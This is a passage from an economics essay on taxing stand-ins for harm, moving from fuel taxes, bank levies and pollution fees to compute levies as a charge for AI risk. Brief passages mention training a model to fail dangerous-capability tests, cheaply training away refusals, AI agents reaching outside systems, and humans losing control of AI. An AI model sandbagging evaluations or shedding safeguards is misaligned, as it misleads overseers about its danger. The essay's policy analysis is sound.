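| Neither | 61 per cent | 50 dollars | 61 per cent |
| Cleaner firm, four times | 6 per cent | 26 dollars | 40 per cent |
| Dirtier firm, four times | 75 per cent | 74 dollars | 84 per cent |

If the cleaner firm didn't respond to the fee, a single fee of 90 dollars would work as well as two separate fees. The cleaner firm would pay far too much but keep producing the right amount.

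The best rate can also be negative. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, give the example of a fuel tax that leads people to drive clean cars much less and dirty cars more. In the two-firm example, suppose each extra dollar of the fee leads the cleaner firm to make four fewer units and the dirtier firm to make one more, because a customer switches. Each extra dollar then prevents 40 dollars of harm but causes 90, so the best policy is a subsidy of about 17 dollars a unit.

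When all payers respond equally, a short formula gives the share of the possible gain that the best single rate recovers:

share recovered = (average harm)² ÷ average of the squared harms.

For the two firms this is 2,500 ÷ 4,100, or 61 per cent again. The share falls quickly when a few units cause most of the harm. In the earlier case where 100 of a firm's 1,000 units posed all the danger, a flat fee would recover 10 per cent of the gain from charging those 100 alone. If only one unit in a thousand were dangerous, it would recover 0.1 per cent.

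### Three tests for a stand-in

A good stand-in has to be higher for payers who cause more harm. A tax on soil erosion, for instance, is a poor way to protect rivers from farm chemicals, because the land that erodes most is not always the land that pollutes most.

The stand-in also has to stay correlated with the harm after the government starts taxing it. The tax gives payers a reason they didn't have before to reduce the stand-in without reducing the harm.

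Finally, lowering the stand-in must also lower the harm. Depots with more dangerous chemicals probably employ more guards, so the number of guards might predict the danger well. But a tax on guards would lead depots to dismiss them, which would make the depots more dangerous.

The choice of stand-in also determines which behaviour changes. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on the electricity a data centre uses would encourage it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves would encourage steadier demand.

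### Fuel taxes as a charge for smog

Petrol is a convenient stand-in for the local air pollution from cars. It passes the last test, since a car that burns less fuel pollutes less. Knittel and Sandler measured how well it passes the first, using about 120 million records from California's compulsory smog checks. Each record contained the car's odometer reading and its emissions of nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. They compared successive checks to see how far each car had gone and how that distance changed with the price of fuel between 1998 and 2008.

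The dirtiest quarter of cars emitted about ten times as much nitrogen oxide per mile as the cleanest quarter. Even cars of the same make, model and year differed a good deal.

The owners of dirty cars also responded more to fuel prices. When the fuel cost of a mile rose by 10 per cent, people drove the average car about 1.5 per cent less over roughly two years. They drove the dirtiest quarter of cars 2.9 per cent less and the cleanest quarter 0.4 per cent more. Part of the reason is that dirty cars tend to be older, and people with lower incomes may own dirtier cars and watch fuel prices more closely. Some households also switched to their more efficient car when fuel became expensive. But the difference remained when Knittel and Sandler compared cars of similar age, and when they allowed for income and the other cars in the household.

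Because dirtier cars respond more to a fuel tax, the best single tax is higher than the average damage. In 1998 the average damage was 61 cents per gallon, but the average weighted by each car's response was 86 cents. A given fuel tax also brings about 90 per cent more health benefit per gallon saved than it would if clean and dirty cars responded equally.

Even so, the fuel tax recovers little of the possible gain. A tax equal to the average damage would leave 73 per cent of the waste from these pollutants, and the best single tax would leave 70 per cent, so getting the weights right helps only slightly. The main problem is that a few very dirty cars raise the average, so even the lower of the two taxes overcharges more than 72 per cent of cars. The published version of the study, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), also finds that the best tax removes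 less than a third of the waste.

Charging different rates to different groups can help a lot if officials choose the right groups. The table shows how much waste the best tax of each kind would leave.

| Rate of tax | Waste remaining |
|---|---|
| Same for every car | 70 per cent |
| Different in each county | 65 per cent |
| Different for each age of car | 34 per cent |
| Different for each county and age | 27 per cent |

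A single tax would also work better if the dirtiest cars were taken off the road. Removing the dirtiest 1 per cent would raise the share of the waste that the tax eliminates from 30 to 38 per cent, and removing the dirtiest quarter would raise it to 58 per cent. Banning the most dangerous units can therefore make a uniform fee on the rest much more effective.

Knittel and Sandler also derive a formula for the case where the logarithm of the harm per unit follows a bell curve and everyone responds in the same way. The best single rate then removes a share e^(−v) of the waste, where v is the variance of that logarithm. For California's cars v is about 1.47, so the share is 23 per cent. If one standard deviation meant a tenfold difference in risk between laboratories, v would be 5.3 and the best uniform fee would remove about half of 1 per cent of the waste. How much real laboratories differ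 can't be inferred from the much wider gap between the estimates of Fouchier and of Lipsitch and Inglesby, because they disagreed about the same kind of work.

### Measuring how good a stand-in is

Jacobsen and colleagues show that officials can often judge a stand-in by fitting a line that predicts each product's true harm from the stand-in, using data on both. The line's R-squared, a standard statistic, is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the gain from perfect fees that a fee on the stand-in can achieve.

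R-squared is based on variation around the average, so it measures only how much the stand-in improves on a flat fee equal to the average harm. Suppose four products do harm of 10, 50, 50 and 90 dollars, and a meter gives a low reading for the first two and a high reading for the last two. A fee based on the meter would be 30 dollars for a low reading and 70 for a high one, so the fee on each product would be 20 dollars too high or too low. The squared errors add up to 1,600, compared with 3,200 under a flat fee of 50 dollars, so R-squared is 0.5. With no fee, the squared errors add up to 13,200. If all four products respond equally, the flat fee already removes 76 per cent of the waste that occurs with no fee, and the metered fee raises this to 88 per cent.

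The method doesn't require an estimate of how people respond to prices, but it assumes that close substitutes don't tend to have similar errors in their fees. If the fees on two similar cars are too low by the same amount, for example, the errors give buyers little reason to switch between them, and the usual calculation of waste is wrong.

Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to four cases. In one, American regulators had rated cars with a fairly inaccurate fuel-economy test, but a policy based on it would still have achieved more than 95 per cent of the possible gain. In another, a policy that ignored where people use their refrigerators lost little of the possible gain, even though power stations in some regions emit more carbon dioxide than those in others. In a third, electricity prices that varied only by broad periods achieved a modest share of the gain from prices that changed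 every hour with the cost of generation.

The fourth case concerned how long cars last. If two models have the same fuel-economy rating but one lasts twice as many miles, it emits about twice as much carbon dioxide over its life. Using average lifetime mileage for each model, Jacobsen and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.29. Fuel-economy rules that ignore durability therefore achieve about a quarter to a third of the gain from rules that account for it. The first and fourth cases suggest that random errors in a meter matter much less than leaving out something that differs systematically between products.

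For a rare catastrophe, officials usually lack the data on true harm that this calculation needs. They could instead compare a stand-in with expert risk estimates or near misses, but a high R-squared would then show only that the stand-in predicts those estimates or near misses.

### How European banks moved their risk

Even good data from before a tax can mislead, because the method assumes that the harm per unit stays the same once people start paying. European banks showed how this assumption can fail.

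After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the International Monetary Fund proposed levies on bank borrowing. A bank that relies heavily on borrowed money can fail after fairly small losses, and its failure hurts other banks, businesses and taxpayers. Borrowing was therefore a reasonable stand-in for the risk a bank posed to others. Some governments refined the levies by exempting insured deposits, charging less for long-term debt, or charging large banks a higher rate.

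*Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015) studied more than 2,700 banks in the European Union from 2004 to 2012. Fourteen countries introduced a levy during this period and thirteen did not. The study left out France, Hungary and Slovenia, whose levies worked differently, and compared banks of roughly the same size before and after the levies began.

Banks that faced a levy borrowed less. The share of their assets funded by shareholders' money rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about 14 per cent. But they also bought riskier assets, and the average official risk weight of those assets rose by about 7 per cent. This cancelled around half of the improvement, or all of it in one check that allowed for different economic shocks in different regions.

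Banking rules help explain why. Regulators require banks to have shareholders' money equal to a minimum percentage of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones. If the minimum is 10 per cent, a bank with 100 euros of assets and an average risk weight of 60 per cent needs 6 euros of shareholders' money. If a levy on borrowing leads the bank to increase that amount to 7 euros, it can raise its average risk weight to 70 per cent and still comply.

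Risk weights are a crude measure, and banks can manipulate them. But banks facing a levy also wrote off more bad loans, which suggests that their lending really became riskier. However, the share prices of listed banks became steadier, so the levies seem to have reduced total risk on average. Most of that reduction came from banks that were already fairly safe. Banks with thin reserves, where reducing risk mattered most, added more asset risk, and in most of the analyses their total risk barely changed.

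Devereux and colleagues suggest adjusting the levy for the riskiness of a bank's assets. That would make it more expensive to swap one kind of risk for the other, though officials would then rely more on the risk weights.

### Rewarding care

Like Shavell's tax on oil shipped, a fee on units gives nobody a reason to take more care with each one.

Suppose a haulage company makes 100 trips a year with dangerous chemicals, and each trip has an expected harm of 30 dollars. Checking the valves before departure would cost 5 dollars a trip and reduce the expected harm to 10 dollars. A fee of 30 dollars a trip that cut the number of trips to 80 would reduce the total expected harm from 3,000 to 2,400 dollars. Checking the valves on all 100 trips would reduce it to 1,000 dollars.

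One fix is a credit for verified safety. If the fee drops to 10 dollars for a trip with a valve check, the company saves 20 dollars in fees by spending 5 on the check. But it might save more by falsifying the records. If false records cost 2 dollars a trip and the only penalty for being caught is paying the full fee, cheating is cheaper than checking unless inspectors catch at least 15 per cent of the false records. If the company also had to pay a 50-dollar fine, catching 5 per cent would be enough.

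This problem is well known from car emissions testing. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* points out that drivers find ways around scheduled tests when a lot depends on the result, so a tax based on the tests would be inaccurate. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions standards led to $22 billion in payments.

Officials can also charge for both the amount of activity and something that predicts the harm per unit. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, used data on 1,261 people and their cars to look for the best combination of taxes on petrol, engine size and the age of the car. This brings the fee closer to the harm, but it rewards only changes to the features it covers. For example, a tax on old cars encourages people to buy newer ones but not to maintain the old ones.

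A refundable deposit works when the harm depends on what happens to an object after somebody has used it. Suppose a dumped battery does 10 dollars of damage, and returning it takes effort that the owner values at 3 dollars. If the shop adds a 10 dollar deposit to the price and refunds it when the battery comes back, the owner will return it. Anyone who dumps a battery loses a deposit equal to the damage, without anyone having to catch them. A government could try the same with samples of dangerous viruses, refunding a laboratory that proves it has destroyed them. But a virus can be copied, so destroying one sample doesn't prove that the laboratory has none left.

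### Charging everyone for the total

When officials can measure the total harm but can't tell who caused it, they may not need a stand-in for each payer. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, published as a journal article in 1988), Segerson considers farms that drain into the same river. Nobody can meter the runoff from each field, and the weather changes how much of it reaches the water, but an official can measure the pollution in the river.

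Her solution is to charge each farm for all the pollution above a target, whoever caused it. Suppose each kilogram of pollution does 30 dollars of damage, and ten farms share a river. Each farm then pays 30 dollars for every kilogram above the target. A farm that prevents one kilogram saves 30 dollars, so it takes every precaution that costs less than that. If the farms instead split the 30 dollars, each would save only 3 dollars by preventing a kilogram and would mostly rely on the others.

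The ten farms together pay 300 dollars for 30 dollars of damage. If pollution falls below the target, the full version of the scheme pays the farms, which costs the government 300 dollars for each kilogram below it. The government can avoid this by replacing the charge with a fixed fine for missing the target. If the last precaution worth taking costs a farm 30 dollars and raises the chance of meeting the target by 1 in 1,000, the fine would have to be 30,000 dollars per farm. Segerson also allows a mixture of the charge and the fine, which limits the payments to farmers.

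The scheme gives farmers a reason to apply fertiliser carefully, such as by not spreading it before heavy rain, as well as to use less of it. They can choose whatever method is cheapest on their own land. However, they can also owe money because of a storm or a careless neighbour, neither of which they can control.

Segerson acknowledges that officials need to know a lot to set the payments, including what precautions cost and how each farm affects the river. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, propose that officials threaten the tax and impose it only if farmers fail to meet the target voluntarily. This can avoid the cost of gathering the information, but some farmers may rely on others to meet the target.

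Farmers must also notice that their own decisions affect the total, as *Nonpoint source pollution taxes and excessive tax burden* points out. This is plausible on a river with ten farms, but probably not on one with 10,000. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) tested such taxes in the laboratory. Participants kept emissions close to the best level when they couldn't communicate, but cut them well below it when they could. That makes sense, because a group of ten that acts together saves 300 dollars in tax by preventing 30 dollars of damage.

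Segerson's tax could let officials charge for a laboratory accident even though they might not know which laboratory a new disease came from. If ten laboratories worked on similar viruses, each could owe the full damage from an outbreak that started at one of them. But officials have to observe the damage before they can charge for it, and after a pandemic the ten laboratories together could pay for very little of it.

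The tax would work better on an early warning sign, such as traces of laboratory strains in the sewers around a research district. These traces would also be a stand-in for the harm, since a laboratory could reduce them by preventing leaks, but perhaps also by sending its waste elsewhere.

### Fees that pay for the damage

Some fees on stand-ins are meant mainly to raise money for dealing with rare harms. The United States taxes each barrel of oil to help pay for spills, and each dose of many vaccines to compensate people the vaccines injure. Both taxes are easy to collect because companies already count barrels and doses.

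A fund that pays for all the damage has to collect the average expected damage per unit. Suppose a country ships 1 billion barrels a year and expects 50 million dollars of spill damage. A tax of 5 cents a barrel would cover the payments. It would also be the right single fee if every barrel were equally dangerous and nobody else paid for the damage. But if shipowners already paid for 80 per cent of it through the courts, both the correct fee and the amount the fund needed would be 1 cent a barrel.

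The oil tax can discourage oil use a little but, like any flat fee, it does almost nothing for safety. The fund can still pay for booms and trained crews before a spill, which a Pigouvian fee doesn't do by itself. Each spill then does less damage, so the correct fee falls.

A funding tax and a corrective fee can also move in opposite directions. A corrective fee should change only when the estimated risk changes, but a government that wants to fill a fund may lower the tax after several quiet years and raise it after a disaster. Quiet years may be weak evidence about the danger, and a disaster may lead the industry to become safer, in which case the fee should fall even as the tax rises.

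Austria's bank levy shows that a levy can raise predictable revenue without giving banks a reason to borrow less. From 2011 to 2013, Austrian banks paid according to their 2010 balance sheets, and the law passed so late in 2010 that they had almost no time to react. Devereux and colleagues therefore treated Austrian banks as though they faced no levy.

Discouraging vaccination would do harm, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect other people. This external benefit is usually a reason for a subsidy. The tax makes sense as a way to pay for rare injuries, and ideally has little effect on how many people get vaccinated. It could encourage safer vaccines only if the rate were lower for vaccines that caused fewer or milder injuries.

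## Computing power as a stand-in for AI risk

Officials can count compute more easily than any other stand-in for AI risk. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to train or run a model, and it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into short pieces called tokens. For every token in training, the chips perform about six operations per parameter. Two of them calculate the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

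training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 1 trillion (10¹²) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At an illustrative rate of 1 dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a compute levy on this run would come to 120 million dollars. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters used.

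### Why compute is a convenient base

Officials can check a developer's figure by applying the rule above, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 174 days for this run. A developer that understated the size of its model would also have to hide some of its chips or some of those days.

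In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan cites *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for the point that compute is detectable and quantifiable. Gan adds that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one.

Large training runs are also expensive, so few companies attempt them, and a tax office would have far fewer payers than it has for a fuel tax. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost around 200 million dollars to pre-train, which is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

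Lawmakers already use compute to decide which models need oversight. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Officials presume that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, according to the Commission guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduces. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose AI.

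California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It also counts integer operations, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

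| Training compute | Legal meaning | Levy at 1 dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose AI in the EU, if the model also generates text, speech, images or video | 100,000 dollars |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | 10 million dollars |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier model in California | 100 million dollars |

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the lower EU criterion fairly straightforward. But a levy requires more precise measurement than a legal threshold. If a developer overstates its compute by half, its bill under a levy always rises by half, while under these laws the mistake matters only if it puts the model over a threshold.

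### How well compute tracks danger

A stand-in for risk must first be larger for more dangerous payers. Compute meets this test fairly well when differences in scale are large. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite experiments in which AI systems perform better as compute increases, along a regular curve. A model built with a thousand times more compute than another of the same generation is very likely to be more capable.

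Compute is a much poorer guide among the leading models of any one period. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their rivals.

OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each new GPT generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. The illustrative levy on that much compute would be $1 billion. But Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI would probably have paid a smaller levy on GPT-5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, including coding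 and search.

Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and its figures are estimates. Epoch AI also expected the next generation to need more compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal may have been temporary. But a fee has to be right for each model when the developer builds it, not just on average over several generations.

A small amount of compute can also add a lot of danger. Suppose somebody uses 10²¹ FLOP to train away a finished model's refusals to help with weapons. The levy on that training would be $1,000.

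Even if danger always rose with compute, a constant fee per unit of compute would be right only if expected harm rose in proportion. If expected harm grew with the square root of compute, a run 100 times as large would add only 10 times the harm, and a rate that suited the smaller run would charge the larger one ten times too much. If the danger appeared only above some level of capability, every run below that level would be charged despite posing no danger. Nobody has enough evidence to tell which of these relationships holds.

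### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the levy on a given capability shrinks while the harm it can do stays the same. If the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer can match the model that incurred a 120-million-dollar levy and pay 40 million dollars a year later, or about 13 million the year after that.

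Officials could raise the rate each year to compensate, but they would have to know how fast algorithms were improving. The table shows the levy on the same capability, in millions of dollars.

| Improvement in algorithms | Yearly change in the rate | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | None | 120 | 40 | 13 |
| Sixfold a year | None | 120 | 20 | 3.3 |
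| Sixfold a year | Tripled | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Threefold a year | Raised sixfold | 120 | 240 | 480 |

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two thus makes the levy wrong by a factor of four after two years.

Real progress is also uneven. Until about 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. New post-training methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent 200 million dollars on pre-training and 2 million on post-training could now spend 20 million and 2 million. A levy proportional to compute would therefore fall by 89 per cent.

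Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough because the data are limited and the saving varies by benchmark. An official who indexed the rate to progress in mathematics could therefore set the wrong fee for a danger that depends on biology. Raising the rate would also increase the cost of any other work the levy covered, such as weather forecasting, even if the algorithms for that work had not improved.

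The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. A yearly review may be enough for a threshold, but a levy can lose most of its value between reviews.

The levy also gives developers another reason to use less compute. This matters for the second test, whether compute stays linked to the harm once the government taxes it. Suppose the chips for the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run cost $180 million. Without a levy, an algorithm that halved the compute would save $90 million. With the levy it would save $150 million, so the developer would be willing to spend more on finding one. Once someone leaks or publishes the method, anyone can use it, including developers in countries without a levy.

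A fee that rises more steeply with size would fall faster as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. In a proposal for a hackathon organised by Apart Research, Sammet and Wale would tax parameters multiplied by training data, which is close to a tax on compute. They preferred a linear formula because somebody might reach a dangerous capability with half the expected parameters. A linear fee would then halve, while a sufficiently steep one could fall to almost nothing. If the compute needed for a capability fell by two-thirds each year, a fee that rose with the square of compute would drop from 120 million dollars to 13 million in one year and 1.5 million in two.

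### Leaders and followers

How much this shrinkage matters depends on who creates the danger. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal argued that AI differs from carbon because the first company to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than the companies that later match it, whereas a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one.

Suppose the first developer adds 100 million dollars of expected harm and four followers add 5 million each. All five train models of the same size, so a compute levy charges them equally. If they all respond to the charge in the same way, the best equal charge is the average expected harm, 24 million dollars. Under the earlier formula for a single rate, this charge achieves only 29 per cent of the benefit of separate fees.

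If the commenter is right, the falling cost of old capabilities is less worrying. At a constant rate per FLOP, a leader whose training runs grew fivefold a year would pay $120 million, then $600 million, then $3 billion, while a follower with last year's capability would pay less and less. The levy would shift towards the leader without anyone adjusting the rate. This would not happen if the leader advanced mainly through better post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

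The commenter suggested charging only for computation above some fraction of what the leading model used, such as 30 per cent. If the leading run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the first 3.6 × 10²⁵ would be free and the leader would owe 84 million dollars. A developer that repeated the same run a year later, when the leader had grown fivefold, would owe nothing. Companies would have a reason to let others go first, which would probably slow the race. But a follower could not calculate its bill if the leader kept the size of its model secret.

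Some dangers do not shrink when a better model appears, which is a bigger problem for the commenter's argument. If nine models can explain how to make a pathogen but refuse to, a tenth that answers adds a great deal of risk, even if it is far behind the frontier. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The argument therefore works better for dangers that come from advancing the frontier than for misuse.

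### Compute outside the final training run

Officials also have to decide which compute to count. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the company spent 5 billion dollars on research compute that year. Pre-training GPT-4.5 cost 200 million dollars, equal to 4 per cent of that amount. A levy on final training runs would thus miss most of the compute used to develop AI, including the compute for experiments that lead to better algorithms.

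Companies can also shift work from training a model to running it, for instance by letting a smaller model reason for longer before it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the trillion-parameter model would use as much compute to generate 60 trillion tokens of answers as it did in training. A levy on training alone would not cover the compute used to generate those answers.

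If the levy also covered running the model, it would add 2 dollars per million tokens. The rate would be the same for a cake recipe as for help with a cyberattack. Since very few requests are dangerous, almost all the money would come from harmless ones. Like any uniform fee, the levy would not change which sectors adopt AI first.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, makes the count harder still. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and also learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the levy is 12 million dollars, although much of its ability comes from the larger model's run, for which the levy was 120 million. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the larger one's compute. A company that owns both models pays for both anyway, but a rival that buys the answers pays a levy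 of only 12 million.

Counting all the compute that went into a model can also lead to absurd results. According to Lawfare, if SB 53 counts the original developer's compute, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. If the law counts only the compute each company adds, however, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier systems with little oversight. The EU's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

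Under a linear levy, each company can pay for the operations it adds, so nobody has to decide who owns the total. Splitting a run into stages does not reduce the bill. But exempting small runs gives developers a reason to divide their work. If the first 10²⁵ FLOP of each model were exempt, a developer would pay nothing for twelve models of that size but 110 million dollars for one model that used the same total. Another commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested training a large model as separate parts and combining them afterwards. Sammet and Wale doubted that this would work for the most capable systems.

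A levy on training compute does not apply to copies of a model, because copying requires no training. Some developers publish their models' parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. The levy on the original training would therefore have to cover the expected harm from every later copy. The developer of an open-weight model should probably pay more than a developer that keeps its weights private, since nobody can recall the copies, but the levy would charge both the same amount if they used the same compute.

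### Whether a levy also cuts safety work

The third test is whether reducing the stand-in also reduces the harm. Developers use compute to make AI systems safer as well as more capable, so a levy could reduce both safety and capability. Jensen and colleagues modeled this problem as a race between developers to produce a new AI system. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. Any developer may cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

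Two equations describe what the compute buys:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ.

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 10% chance of causing one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. A and B are constants.

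Jensen and colleagues found that when the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. This is because multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α ÷ β, the exponent is negative, so smaller systems are safer even though developers spend less on protecting them.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer starts with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a levy leads them to cut both kinds of compute to a quarter of their initial levels.

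| Extra difficulty of making powerful systems safe (θ) | Change in the odds against disaster | New chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fall from 9 to 6.4 | 13.6 per cent |
| 1 | Stay at 9 | 10 per cent |
| 2 | Rise from 9 to 18 | 5.3 per cent |

A compute levy could therefore make AI more dangerous. The row closest to the truth depends on how safety improves with compute, which Jensen and colleagues acknowledge has been studied far less than performance. They cite one experiment in which larger models improved in helpfulness and harmlessness at similar rates, and they see this as a possible argument for making compute cheaper. But a chatbot's polite refusals are weak evidence about whether people could control a much more powerful system.

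Prices in the model can also differ between developers. A large enough subsidy for one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its subsidized compute on safety. Smaller subsidies can backfire, even when they go to a developer that is somewhat more careful than the others, because its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers value only winning the race. A developer that also wanted a more powerful system for its own sake would not switch as much of its compute to safety.

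Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples on a computer, and did not prove that they hold in general. In their model, compute is the only input, and no developer can enter or leave the race. A real levy might drive out smaller developers, which would reduce competitive pressure on the rest but also concentrate power in fewer companies.

### Reserving compute for safety

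A government could try to avoid the problem by exempting safety work from the levy, or by requiring developers to reserve a share of their compute for it. Gan studies the second option in a model of one developer during the period when AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at everything. The developer initially uses 50 per cent of its compute for research to make models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending with humans losing control of AI.

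That probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that it is not an estimate. He also runs the model with a probability of 25 per cent. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion. Half of the learning at the original safety share happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

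A regulator in the model can take away up to 11.5 per cent of the value that customers get from AI during the period. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35 per cent and the safety share can rise from 5 to about 15 per cent. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent without delaying any new capability.

The timing of safety compute matters almost as much as the amount. If the developer puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and reduces the share later, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent for the same loss to customers. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less while models are weak and compute is scarce. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same approach reduces it to about 14 per cent.

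The extra compute could instead come from capability research. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers costs less if they can use the compute that capability research frees when the period ends. Taking it from capability research costs less in every case if research begins with more than about 64 per cent of the compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal work.

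Gan's model has no prices and does not compare fees with limits, so it cannot show how high a levy should be. It does suggest that a levy on all compute could fall on the wrong activity, because the levy would charge the same rate for serving customers as for research. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, whatever the total. A levy that reduced every use by the same proportion would then slow capability research but not safety learning. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the same levy would reduce what safety work achieves. There is little evidence for either model's assumption about how safety work depends on compute.

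An exemption or a reserved share also requires officials to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan considers harder than distinguishing training a model from running one. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but its staff had labelled the work on a best-effort basis. The labels would become less reliable if a levy depended on them. A developer that relabelled a tenth of the 120-million-dollar run as safety work would save 12 million dollars.

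Some safety research also advances capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and more useful. In Gan's tests at the 11.5 per cent limit, a regulator who had to fix the shares in advance did almost as well as one who knew exactly how safety research worked, as long as that research did not also advance capability. If it did, the fixed rule could leave the chance of catastrophe about 5 or 6 percentage points higher than necessary.

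### Charging for dangerous capability

Officials could instead charge for what a model can do. They might test whether it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, and set a fee for each ability. The fees would not shrink as algorithms improved, and the developer of a distilled model would pay for the abilities the model had learned.

The AI Act already allows the European Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, since the same model is more dangerous when it can act on other computers. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems depended on the agents' permissions and how people had set up the tests, which compute records don't show.

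A practical disadvantage of capability fees is that a developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it. SB 53 directs California's officials to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before training. Definitions based on compute meet all three criteria better than those based on capability.

Every base also gives companies some way to pay less without becoming safer.

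| Base | How a company could pay less without reducing the danger |
|---|---|
| Compute in the final training run | Do more of the work in experiments or while running the model, or distil somebody else's model |
| All compute | Find more efficient algorithms, or move the work abroad |
| Parameters × amount of data | Train on the same data several times |
| Revenue from AI | Keep the most dangerous model for internal use |
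| Measured dangerous capability | Train the model to fail the tests, or submit a weaker version |

The last kind of gaming is hiding evidence of danger, as a laboratory might if each accident it reported raised its fee. If a developer must pay 50 million dollars for every dangerous ability it finds in a model, it has a reason not to look, or to test badly. An independent tester may not notice, because it is hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has been trained not to show it.

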